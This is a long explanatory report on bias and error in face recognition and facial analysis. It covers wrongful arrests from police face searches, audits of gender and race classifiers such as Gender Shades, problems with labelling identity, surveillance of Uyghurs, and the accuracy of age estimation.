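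The effect can be large. The chances in this table are invented. In both cases, the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before the line-up.

| | Suspect found through other evidence | Suspect found by a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Witness picks the suspect if guilty | 60% | 60% |
| Witness picks the suspect if innocent | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of guilt once the witness has picked the suspect | 86% | 55% |

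So the same confident witness provides strong evidence in one case and almost none in the other. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls them "rigged" and says that such a line-up led to each known wrongful arrest from a face match in Detroit.

Warnings to officers have not worked well. Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that officers who obey the warning and take another step can make matters worse, because that step often repeats the software's mistake. Useful checks rely on information that does not depend on the face, such as where the suspect was on the day of the crime. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

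Under Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, police there may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They also may not put someone in a line-up because of a match unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* adds that the city must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain a warrant, and that the court can enforce the terms for four years. Detroit admitted no liability under ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024).

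Courts may push other departments the same way. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who had allegedly relied only on a face match to arrest him for cheque fraud. Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, he also denied the detective the immunity that often protects American police from lawsuits. The judge did not decide how much a line-up counts as corroboration.

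### How many people police have wrongly arrested

Yu and Wessler's April 2026 list names 14 people in the US. Osorio is not on it, so the total is at least 15. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026. One of them, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit.

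The true number is probably higher, because people often don't know that software played a part in their arrest. A Washington Post investigation, summarised by the AI Incident Database, found that police in Miami ran 2,500 face searches between 2020 and 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7% of the defendants learned that police had used the technology, so most could not challenge the search.

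Wessler knew of at least seven cases in April 2024, so the known total has roughly doubled since. This doesn't mean that wrongful arrests have doubled, because nine of the 14 arrests on the newer list had already happened by April 2024, and Kimberlee Williams's arrest took about five years to become public.

Most of the 14 people are Black, according to Yu and Wessler, who don't give an exact figure. Dillon and Kimberlee Williams are white. The list alone can't show that the algorithms are biased, though many people cite it as evidence of that, because it doesn't include figures on whom police search for. Suppose exactly eight of the 14 are Black, or 57%, which is the lowest number that counts as "most". If 57% of searches were also for Black suspects, the risk of a wrongful arrest per search would be the same for Black people as for others. If only 30% were, the risk would be about three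 times as high for Black people.

American police do not publish national figures of this kind. The laboratory results make it likely that algorithms contribute to the pattern, but so could police decisions about which crimes to investigate with face searches, whose mugshots to keep and how much to check before an arrest. The list does show that these arrests keep happening and that the same few omissions recur.

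### What British inspectors found

Britain has somewhat better figures. Police there ran 291,341 searches of existing images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which summarises the police inspectorate's report. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that police had evidence of a positive match in only 81 of 4,006 searches, or 2%. The Scottish searches may have been harder, but the rates probably differ mainly because the 74% includes any face the software returned, while the 2% includes only those that police found useful.

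When the government published the evidence of bias in its search algorithm in December 2025, its *Summary* said police were "confident" that training and working practices protected the public. The government also asked the inspectorate to check. But according to Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, the inspectors' report of November 2026 found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is the police term for searching existing images.) Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match.

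The inspectors also found weaknesses before and after the search. Some users uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, and according to CaraComp, police do not always record their searches. Without a record, nobody can find out why someone became a suspect or count how often the checks fail. The Information Commissioner's Office had reached a similar view that summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the office found forces complied with data protection rules less well in these searches than when they used live cameras.

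The police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, Ben Russell, replied that forces remain committed to using it ethically and proportionately. The inspectors wanted clearer law, stronger national standards and better oversight, but did not ask forces to stop using the technology.

Human review can fail to correct a wrong match. In early 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old from Southampton, for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Facial recognition software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. He offered officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but they took him into custody anyway, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after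 somebody attacked him on a night out.

The force later wrote to Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the force still denied racial profiling, because officers had compared the images themselves before arresting him. The officers may not have intended to profile him, but the software had already picked out a man who resembled the burglar, so their comparison was not independent of it. Officers who look only at the two faces will often repeat whatever bias the algorithm has.

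### Bias in the software and bias in who is scanned

An algorithm can make more errors for one group than another, and police can also scan one group more often. The two effects multiply:

wrong matches per resident = scans per resident × wrong matches per scan

Suppose police scan members of one group four times as often as everyone else. Even if the algorithm errs equally often for every group, that group gets four times as many wrong matches per resident. If the algorithm also errs twice as often for them, they get eight times as many. A perfect algorithm would make no wrong matches, but officers would still stop and photograph people in that group four times as often.

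South Wales Police officers can photograph someone with a phone and compare the face with custody pictures and other databases. In 2025, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those the officers selected for scans, although they are about 7% of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Per resident, they were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained the figures from the force through a freedom of information request.

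Population may be the wrong comparison, because police mostly scan people they suspect of something. Ethnic minority people make up 11% of arrests in the area, and the ratio falls to about 2.5 when measured against arrests. The numbers are small, at 257 adults and 14 children, but chance is an unlikely explanation because 11% of 271 people is about 30, and 24% is about 65. Arrests are also an imperfect comparison, since they depend on whom officers choose to stop.

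These figures don't show that each scan was unjustified. About one in ten was for a suspected missing person, and officers used the app about once a fortnight to identify someone who had died. Where the app found a match, 48% of cases led to an arrest and a third to no further action. The force accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and said it was reviewing its approach. Replacing the algorithm would not change those figures, because officers choose whom to scan before they use the software.

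Essex police paused their use of live facial recognition cameras after academics found that the software was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Identifying people more often can mean more correct matches as well as more wrong ones. Even if every match were correct, a wanted Black person would be more likely to be caught than a wanted white person walking past the same camera.

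### The police case for live cameras

Police accuracy figures are best for live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. POST reports that London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and that the technology led to 962 arrests. About one alert in 200 was wrong. Few other police methods for choosing whom to stop are likely to be as accurate.

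Live cameras might do better than searches of old footage for several reasons. A watchlist is far smaller than a national database, so each face has fewer chances to match a stranger's. The police choose the camera and where to put it. An officer meets the person within minutes and can ask who they are, whereas a detective with an old still may have only a photograph and a name. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* says that officers must form their own reasonable grounds before making an arrest.

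Errors can look rarer when they are compared with everyone scanned instead of with the people stopped. In a trial in Western Australia, cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced nine incorrect alerts and 122 arrests. That is about one error for every 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. Nearly all of the people scanned were never at risk of arrest, so the first figure is a poor guide to how far an officer should trust an alert. Civil Liberties Australia has disputed how the police there calculated their error rate.

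The Metropolitan Police reported that eight of its ten false alerts were for Black people. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and if the police put the cameras mostly in areas with many Black residents, that placement would account for part of the imbalance.

A false alert near London Bridge in February 2024 led officers to stop Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who tries to keep young people away from knife crime. They held him for more than 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he showed them identification. He and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the force in the High Court, which heard the case in January 2026. Their main argument was that the force's policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, and a lower error rate would not remove that discretion.

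### Shops and immigration officers

Private companies also act on matches, usually with less oversight. From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Because of wrong matches, staff confronted customers, told some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, had stored poor-quality pictures and had not trained staff properly. The complaint also describes bias in where the system was used and in how accurate it was. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition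 were in other areas. The system produced more false matches in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas.

A company's match can also lead to an arrest. In 2023, the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, wrongly matched Jason Killinger to someone else, and the city's police arrested him. The Innocence Project and the ACLU have taken up his case (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). Police who receive a match from a business may know even less about the search than police who request their own.

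US immigration officers have gone furthest in acting immediately on a match. Since 2025, they have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government databases for their names and immigration status. According to an official document that the news site 404 Media published after revealing the app, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs, even those of citizens, for 15 years.

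Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said immigration officials had told the committee that they treat a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. By this account, an officer may disregard a birth certificate that shows the person is a US citizen. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that officers had scanned a detained woman twice and the app had given two different names, at least one of which was wrong. An officer who disregards identity papers in favour of the app loses one of the few quick ways to discover such a mistake.

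## Sorting faces by gender and race

Companies use software that classifies faces by gender and race to target advertising and study shoppers, and researchers use it to look for bias in other AI systems. Someone whom software misidentifies can show the mistake with a birth certificate or an alibi, but there may be no comparable proof that a label such as "male" or "South Asian" is wrong, because people, their documents and strangers can disagree about a person's gender or race.

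### A list of answers chosen in advance

The simple classifier described earlier produces one score for one category. To choose among several, developers give each category its own weights, and the software computes a score for each:

z_k = w_k · x + b_k

As before, x is the embedding, and w_k and b_k are the weights and the constant for category k. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

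p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Developers choose the categories before the software processes any faces. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) identifies four that many research datasets share: Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. The table shows invented scores that software with these four categories might give a photograph of an Indigenous woman from Peru.

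| Category | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.2 | 10% |
| White | 0.9 | 21% |
| East Asian | 1.6 | 41% |
| South Asian | 1.2 | 28% |

If a woman fits none of the software's four racial categories, it can still report that she is East Asian, because softmax converts the four scores into probabilities that always add up to 100%. Only the differences between the scores affect these probabilities. If all four scores were five points lower because her face resembled nothing in the training pictures, the probabilities would be the same.

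Khan and Fu point out that the list also has no clear place for the hundreds of millions of people in the Middle East and North Africa, and that no single category can describe someone of mixed race. Gender classifiers with only two categories cannot correctly classify a non-binary person.

Developers can add an option such as "unclear", which helps with blurred pictures. Adding more identities to the list helps less. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), researchers let a vision-language model label people in AI-generated pictures as "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear". The model chose "nonbinary" for 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about one in 17,000. People can be non-binary without looking any particular way, so a picture may not give the software the information it needs to apply the label.

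For International Women's Day in 2019, some ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. A woman misclassified as a man would have had to pay the full fare or find someone to complain to.

### Gender Shades

The best-known test of gender classifiers is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It was run in 2017, and the companies that made the classifiers have since replaced or withdrawn the versions tested. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked the photos other researchers were using to measure accuracy. In one set, published by the US government, 80% of the people had lighter skin and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A classifier could have misclassified all of those women and still scored above 95%.

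Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because those parliaments had many women, and because most people in the three African countries have dark skin and most in the three Nordic countries have light skin. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The researchers called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". They judged gender by names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance, without asking the politicians.

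They then ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the share of each group that the software got wrong.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

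An error rate of a third is very poor, since guessing would be wrong half the time. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set but at least 61% of each product's errors. Neither the overall figures nor the separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people show this concentration of errors. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so neither skin type nor sex alone would have predicted its high error rate on darker-skinned women.

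Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa to test whether picture quality explained the differences in accuracy, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. The South African portraits were of good and even quality and included people of all skin types. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women in this group, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

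The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, and within seven months all three had released new versions. A follow-up audit in August 2018 used the same portraits and found that the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The auditors also tested two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's classifier misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

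Public criticism seems to have prompted the improvements, although nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. The speed of the repairs shows that the original errors were avoidable. But good results on these portraits don't guarantee good results elsewhere, because the paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the test set and tune its software to it.

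Error rates can vary widely depending on how errors are counted. IBM announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while the auditors measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

### Whether skin colour causes the errors

*Gender Shades* could not show why the software failed. About 97% of the European politicians had lighter skin and 86% of the African ones darker skin, so differences in skin colour coincided with differences in face shape, hairstyle and many other features. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that dark skin might not be fully responsible for the errors.

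Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested this by changing only the skin in each face. The team, mostly from IBM, collected a similar set of 1,204 portraits and found that light and dark skin in them differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue. They could therefore lighten or darken a person's skin by adjusting its brightness, either by a fixed amount throughout or with a slower method that gave more natural results.

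IBM's classifier gave each picture a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). When Muthukumar and colleagues used the simple method to lighten the skin of the 212 darker-skinned women in the pictures, 87% of the scores moved by no more than 0.1, and the classifier corrected only five of its errors. With the slower method, it corrected nine. When they darkened the skin of the 296 lighter-skinned women, the classifier made at most two new errors. The team concluded that skin type by itself has a "minimal effect".

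That is slightly too strong. The classifier originally got only about 35 of the darker-skinned women wrong, so lightening corrected between a seventh and a quarter of the errors. But most of the errors remained, and something other than skin colour must account for them. The experiment also used well-lit portraits, so it doesn't cover cameras that lose detail in dark skin.

Most of the women whom the classifier got wrong had short hair, so the researchers next tested whether hair explained the errors. The gap in accuracy between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women persisted when they cropped out the hair and used other classifiers. They then built their own network and searched for the smallest part of each picture that was enough to produce the answer "female". This was often the lips, eyes and cheeks, and make-up contributed to the result. The evidence about IBM's product is indirect,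 because the researchers could not inspect it. They had trained their own network on photographs of celebrities, who wear more make-up than most people and in that dataset were mostly light-skinned. If commercial training data is skewed in the same way, adding darker-skinned celebrities would only partly fix the problem.

### Later audits

In *Face the Facts*, Owens, Freiburger and colleagues repeated the exercise between December 2022 and May 2023 with people who had stated their own gender and race. They ran 1,492 photographs from psychology databases, all with neutral expressions, through four systems. Amazon's Rekognition was right 98.4% of the time, Kairos 96.3%, Face++ 93.2% and DeepFace, a publicly available program, 72.5%.

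All four systems made more errors for Black women than for any other group. The difference was small for Kairos, which misclassified 16 of 180 Black women and 6 of 151 Black men. DeepFace correctly classified only 20% of Black women, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Race made a statistically significant difference among women in every system, but no detectable difference among men.

Owens and colleagues also used face averaging, a technique from psychology. They aligned the faces and averaged the pixels to make one composite of the Black women a system had labelled correctly and another of those it had labelled as men. The second composite generally looked darker. This doesn't contradict the brightness experiment, because a composite shows which features go together with errors, and darker skin can go together with other features that cause them. The two teams also tested different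 products.

DeepFace's weakness matters because researchers use it to measure bias in other systems. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used it to label 8,100 AI-generated pictures of people in various occupations, and it labelled 76% of them as men. The paper argues that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could explain so high a figure. But the statistics in *Face the Facts* imply that DeepFace has made such an error, mistaking nearly half of the women for men and almost no men for women. That alone would lead it to label about 74% of pictures as men in a set split evenly between the sexes.

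The paper's manual check is a better defence of the finding. One of the researchers looked at 50 pictures and disagreed with DeepFace about two. If DeepFace had been wrong as often as it was on the psychology photographs, there would probably have been about 12 disagreements. So the finding probably holds, but the check relied on one person's judgement of a small sample.

Other recent audits test classifiers on artificial faces, which are easy to make in any combination of sex, race and expression. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a test on 1,832 faces generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace, a classifier for race and gender, and CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions, classified race correctly 95–96% of the time and gender more than 99% of the time. DeepFace was correct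 88% of the time for race and 93% for gender.

The labels that the paper calls "known-correct" record only what the researchers asked the image generator to draw. A generator asked for a Black woman will tend to draw a typical one, and a classifier trained on similar pictures will classify that image easily. Real people are more varied, so the software would probably score lower on them.

Gender classifiers do much worse on faces generated from unusual prompts. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7% of the women that Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older image generator, drew as "happy", but only 11.3% of those it drew as "unhappy". The accuracy of InsightFace, another classifier, fell from 84.8% to 28.5%. The classifiers may treat a smile as a sign of a woman, or the generator may give unhappy women more masculine faces, and this kind of test can't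 easily separate the two explanations. With a newer version of the generator, results were better for some classifiers and traits and worse for others. Doh's doctoral thesis, *Faces in the Machine* (2025–26), also found that making generated faces more or less attractive affected how accurately software classified their gender.

### Transgender and non-binary people

Most of these audits keep the assumption that everyone is visibly either a man or a woman. Os Keyes studied 58 papers from 30 years of research and found that more than 90% treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*.

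Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested how commercial services classify people who don't fit that assumption. They collected 2,450 faces from Instagram, where people had described their own gender in hashtags, and ran them through the services. For pictures tagged "woman", four services were right 95.1% to 100% of the time, according to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), which reprints some of the results. For transgender people, the services were wrong more than a third of the time, according to CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019). They were always wrong for non-binary people, because none of them could return "non-binary" as an answer.

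The exact rates are dated because the products have changed since 2019, and people who tag their gender on Instagram may not be typical. Training on more pictures of transgender men and women might reduce the errors for them, but more training won't help non-binary people while the software has only two gender categories.

Keyes rejects the idea of repairing the software, because it decides people's gender without asking them: "a trans-inclusive system for non-consensually defining someone's gender is a contradiction". The objection would hold even if a classifier labelled all transgender women as female, because it would still be making a decision that Keyes thinks is theirs to make. Strangers also guess each other's gender, but people can correct a stranger. *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026) cites research in which people often found it worse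 to be misgendered by software than by a person, partly because they could not easily correct the mistake.

Ferreira and Valença compared documents from Google, Amazon and Face++ with a list of good practices. Google had removed gender labels from its image analysis service, saying that appearance does not reveal gender. Amazon and Face++ still offered gender classification, and neither said much about its training data.

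The gender that software assigns to a person can also affect the other labels it gives them. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) reports that one labelling service applied the word "Sexy" only to people it had classified as female. More generally, the service gave women labels about their looks and men labels about education.

### Datasets that disagree about the same faces

Most race and gender labels come from observers, who may not all follow the same rules. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases and found no consistent set of racial categories. Gender was nearly always "male" or "female", and few of the databases' creators explained how each face's label was chosen.

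To measure how much labellers' rules matter, Khan and Fu trained a separate classifier on each of four datasets with the same four racial categories, so that each classifier would learn the rule its dataset's labellers had followed. They then had all four classifiers label the same faces.

A classifier trained on a dataset called BFW matched BFW's labels for 90% of faces, but matched the labels in another dataset, FairFace, for only 64%. BFW has about 25 photographs of each person, so the classifier had probably learned from other pictures of the people in its BFW test, which may account for part of the gap. The classifier trained on FairFace, which has one photograph each of about 72,000 people, was more consistent, matching 86% of labels in its own dataset and 78–87% in the others.

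Khan and Fu measured agreement among all four classifiers with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Its average over the datasets was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white. Khan and Fu then collected pictures of people from eight ethnic groups.

| Ethnic group | Agreement between classifiers (kappa) |
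|---|---|
| Korean | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 0.35 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 pictures, so the figures are rough, but agreement varied widely between groups. The classifiers almost always agreed about Koreans and Icelanders, and often disagreed about Filipinos and Sardinians. Khan and Fu think the datasets encode stereotypes. On this view, classifiers agree about Black faces because the datasets contain a narrow range of them, and the low agreement about Ethiopians supports this explanation. Among people labelled white, the classifiers were most likely to agree about blonds.

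The disagreement might instead come from the small number of faces in each dataset. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. The three classifiers from one dataset usually agreed with each other slightly more than classifiers from four different datasets did, even though each had learned from far fewer pictures. That suggests the labellers of different datasets followed different rules. However, pictures from one source also share lighting and style, which could produce some of the extra agreement.

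The errors were also concentrated among some people, who received contradictory labels in many of their photographs. If a company removes a bias against "South Asian" faces as one dataset defines them, the change may not help people whom another dataset would label South Asian.

Software now does much of this labelling. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes labels for the people in a huge collection of web pictures used to train AI models. Three AI models guessed the race of people in a sample of 7 million pictures, and the researchers used those guesses to train a classifier for the whole collection. Two people then checked 648 pictures. The researchers stress that the labels reflect only how people look, not how they identify.

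### What each kind of label can measure

Auditors can use the race or gender that people state for themselves, a category that an observer assigns, or a rating of skin tone.

| Label | Who decides | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identified | The person in the picture | Whether members of a group get more errors | How strangers see them |
| Assigned | An observer or a classifier | Whether people who look to others like members get more errors | Anyone whose identity doesn't match their looks |
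| Skin tone | An observer or an instrument | Whether errors increase with darker skin | Face shape, hair and culture |

Whether an observer or the person pictured should supply the label depends on the harm being studied. If a shop guard follows customers who look Black to him, the category he assigns matters more than the one they would choose. Khan and Fu cite other scholars who defend racial categories in research for this reason. But when testing whether gender classification software fails transgender men, only the men themselves can supply the label, because an observer who mistook them for women would count the software's mistakes as correct answers.

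Buolamwini and Gebru classified faces by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and people who identify as Black can have very different skin tones. But the Fitzpatrick scale is too coarse to describe skin tone well worldwide. Dermatologists use it to judge the risk of skin cancer, and three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white, which leaves few types for everyone else. A proper assessment uses a questionnaire and an instrument that measures reflected light, but the dermatologist for *Gender Shades* had only photographs. Partly for this reason, the researchers merged the six types into two groups.

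Owens and colleagues accept the advantages of measuring skin tone but prefer self-identified race, because racial groups differ on average in more than skin tone. The brightness experiment supports this preference. If skin colour causes only a minority of the errors, an auditor who records only skin tone will detect a problem but learn little about its source. Self-identification also has limits. The databases that Owens and colleagues used offered only "man" and "woman", so the study could not include anyone who would have given a different answer.

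### Software that looks for Uyghurs

A correct classification can also do harm. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues describe how the Chinese government uses face recognition and classification to watch the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom it has increasingly detained in re-education camps. Developers trained the software to pick out and track people who look Uyghur.

The usual measures of quality are misleading here. Suppose a city has a million residents, 10,000 of them Uyghurs. The error rates in this table are invented.

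| | Older software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Uyghurs flagged | 80% | 99% |
| Share of others flagged | 2% | 0.1% |
| Uyghurs flagged | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Uyghurs missed | 2,000 | 100 |
| Others flagged | 19,800 | 990 |

The improved software would score higher on any accuracy test, and most residents would be better off because it flags fewer of them by mistake. Uyghurs would be worse off, because the police would miss only 100 of them and would no longer have to sort through almost 20,000 wrong alerts. Collecting more pictures of a minority, a common remedy for bias against it, would help the police make these improvements.

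Errors would not reliably protect Uyghurs either. The older software would still flag most of them, along with thousands of other people whom the police might then stop. The people at risk need the government not to use the software, and making the training data better or worse would not prevent its use.

### Why auditors still need labels

Even after cases like this, the main argument for labelling faces by race or gender is that auditors need the labels to find bias. Without labels for skin type and sex, tests on the parliamentary portraits would have shown only that Microsoft's classifier was right 93.7% of the time. Khan and Fu, who are sceptical of racial categories, still say that measuring fairness in practice requires references to groups that exist in the real world. Ferreira and Valença, who are equally critical of gender recognition, say that without such measures one could check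 whether software is accurate but not whether it is fair.

This argument supports labelling test pictures, but it does little to justify selling software that labels passers-by. An auditor needs labels for a few hundred or a few thousand people, who can agree to take part and describe themselves, as the volunteers in the British police tests did. Doh suggests replacing rigid lists of races with categories that suit the place and purpose of each test, which is also easier on a small scale.

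Researchers can't always ask people how they identify. Web pictures show hundreds of millions of people, too many to ask, and the people in AI-generated pictures don't exist. Researchers who want to know whether an image generator draws mostly white men have to rely on appearance, which is what matters for that question.

Mistakes in the group labels distort an audit's results. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a system makes errors for 2% of group A and 10% of group B. If the auditor mislabels one person in ten in each group, and these mistakes are unrelated to the system's errors, the measured error rates will be 2.8% for A and 9.2% for B, making a fivefold difference look roughly threefold.

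The distortion can be worse if the two kinds of mistake are related. If an auditor checks one gender classifier against labels from another, both may mistake the same short-haired Black women for men. The audit will then count those women as correctly classified men.

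## Estimating age from a face

Age estimates are easier to check than gender or race classifications, because testers can usually compare them with a date of birth. Testers can therefore measure the size of each error and work out how a difference in accuracy between two groups affects people when the estimates are used to enforce a legal age limit.

### How software estimates an age

An age estimator takes one picture and returns a number, such as 23.4. It doesn't compare the face with a stored one, so the operator can delete the picture at once. A simple estimator works like the simple classifier described earlier, but doesn't squeeze the weighted total into a score between 0 and 1:

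estimated age = w · x + b

Developers train it on photographs labelled with people's true ages.

Developers could instead train a classifier to decide only whether a person is over 18. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) invited developers to submit such classifiers for *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, NIST's first test of age estimation in ten years. Most ran their age estimator and compared the result with the age limit, and the researchers found no evidence that a dedicated classifier does better.

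The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. If the software guesses two years too high for one person, four years too low for another and three years too high for a third, the mean absolute error is three years.

Estimates also change for reasons unrelated to age. When Patrick Grother, one of the researchers, filmed himself for a minute, the algorithms' estimates changed by several years as he talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses. The team also tested 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself daily since 2000. All six algorithms nearly always overestimated his age, with average errors of 3.8 to 9.7 years. A second photograph may correct an error caused by a smile, but it won't help someone whose age the software consistently overestimates.

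Age estimates are more accurate when the algorithm also has an earlier photograph of the same person at a known age. In NIST's tests, this cut the mean absolute error of one Idemia algorithm from 3.02 to 1.99 years. But the operator then needs a picture linked to a birth date, which removes much of the privacy that makes age estimation attractive.

### The challenge age

Suppose a website must keep out people under 18 and admits everyone the software judges to be 18 or over. If the software overestimates as often as it underestimates, someone a day short of 18 will get in about half the time. Operators therefore set a challenge age above the legal limit and ask anyone who appears younger than that for further proof. A common challenge age for a limit of 18 is 25.

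How many 17-year-olds still get through depends on how often the software makes very large errors. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the true age. Its standard deviation is then about 1.25 times the mean absolute error (MAE). Someone who has just turned 17 passes only if the software adds at least eight years, so

share who pass = 1 − Φ(8 / (1.25 × MAE))

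where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its centre. On the visa photographs that NIST used in both 2014 and 2024, the best algorithm's mean absolute error fell from 4.3 to 3.1 years. The table shows what those two figures would imply.

| True age | Result at a challenge age of 25 | MAE of 3.1 years | MAE of 4.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Passes without proof | 2% | 7% |
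| 22 | Has to show proof | 78% | 71% |
| 30 | Has to show proof | 10% | 18% |

When the average error is 39% larger, about three and a half times as many 17-year-olds get through, because a 17-year-old gets through only when the error is extreme. If the columns represented two groups of people using the same website, the group with the larger error would have more minors wrongly admitted and more 30-year-olds wrongly stopped.

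A consistent error in one direction has a different effect. Suppose the software makes one group look two years older on average, with the same spread as in the 3.1-year column. About 6% of its 17-year-olds would pass, up from 2%, and 4% of its 30-year-olds would have to show proof, down from 10%. The mean absolute error would rise only from 3.1 to 3.5 years. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that this measure is unsuitable for judging age checks, because it doesn't show how many people the software estimates to be much older than they are.

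### NIST's results by sex and region of birth

NIST used about 11.5 million photographs from four government archives: visa applications in Mexico, police mugshots, pictures from US immigration offices and webcam pictures from border crossings. To compare ethnic groups, the researchers used country of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. They grouped 34 countries into six regions and left out countries such as the UK and the US, which have a lot of immigration from other continents.

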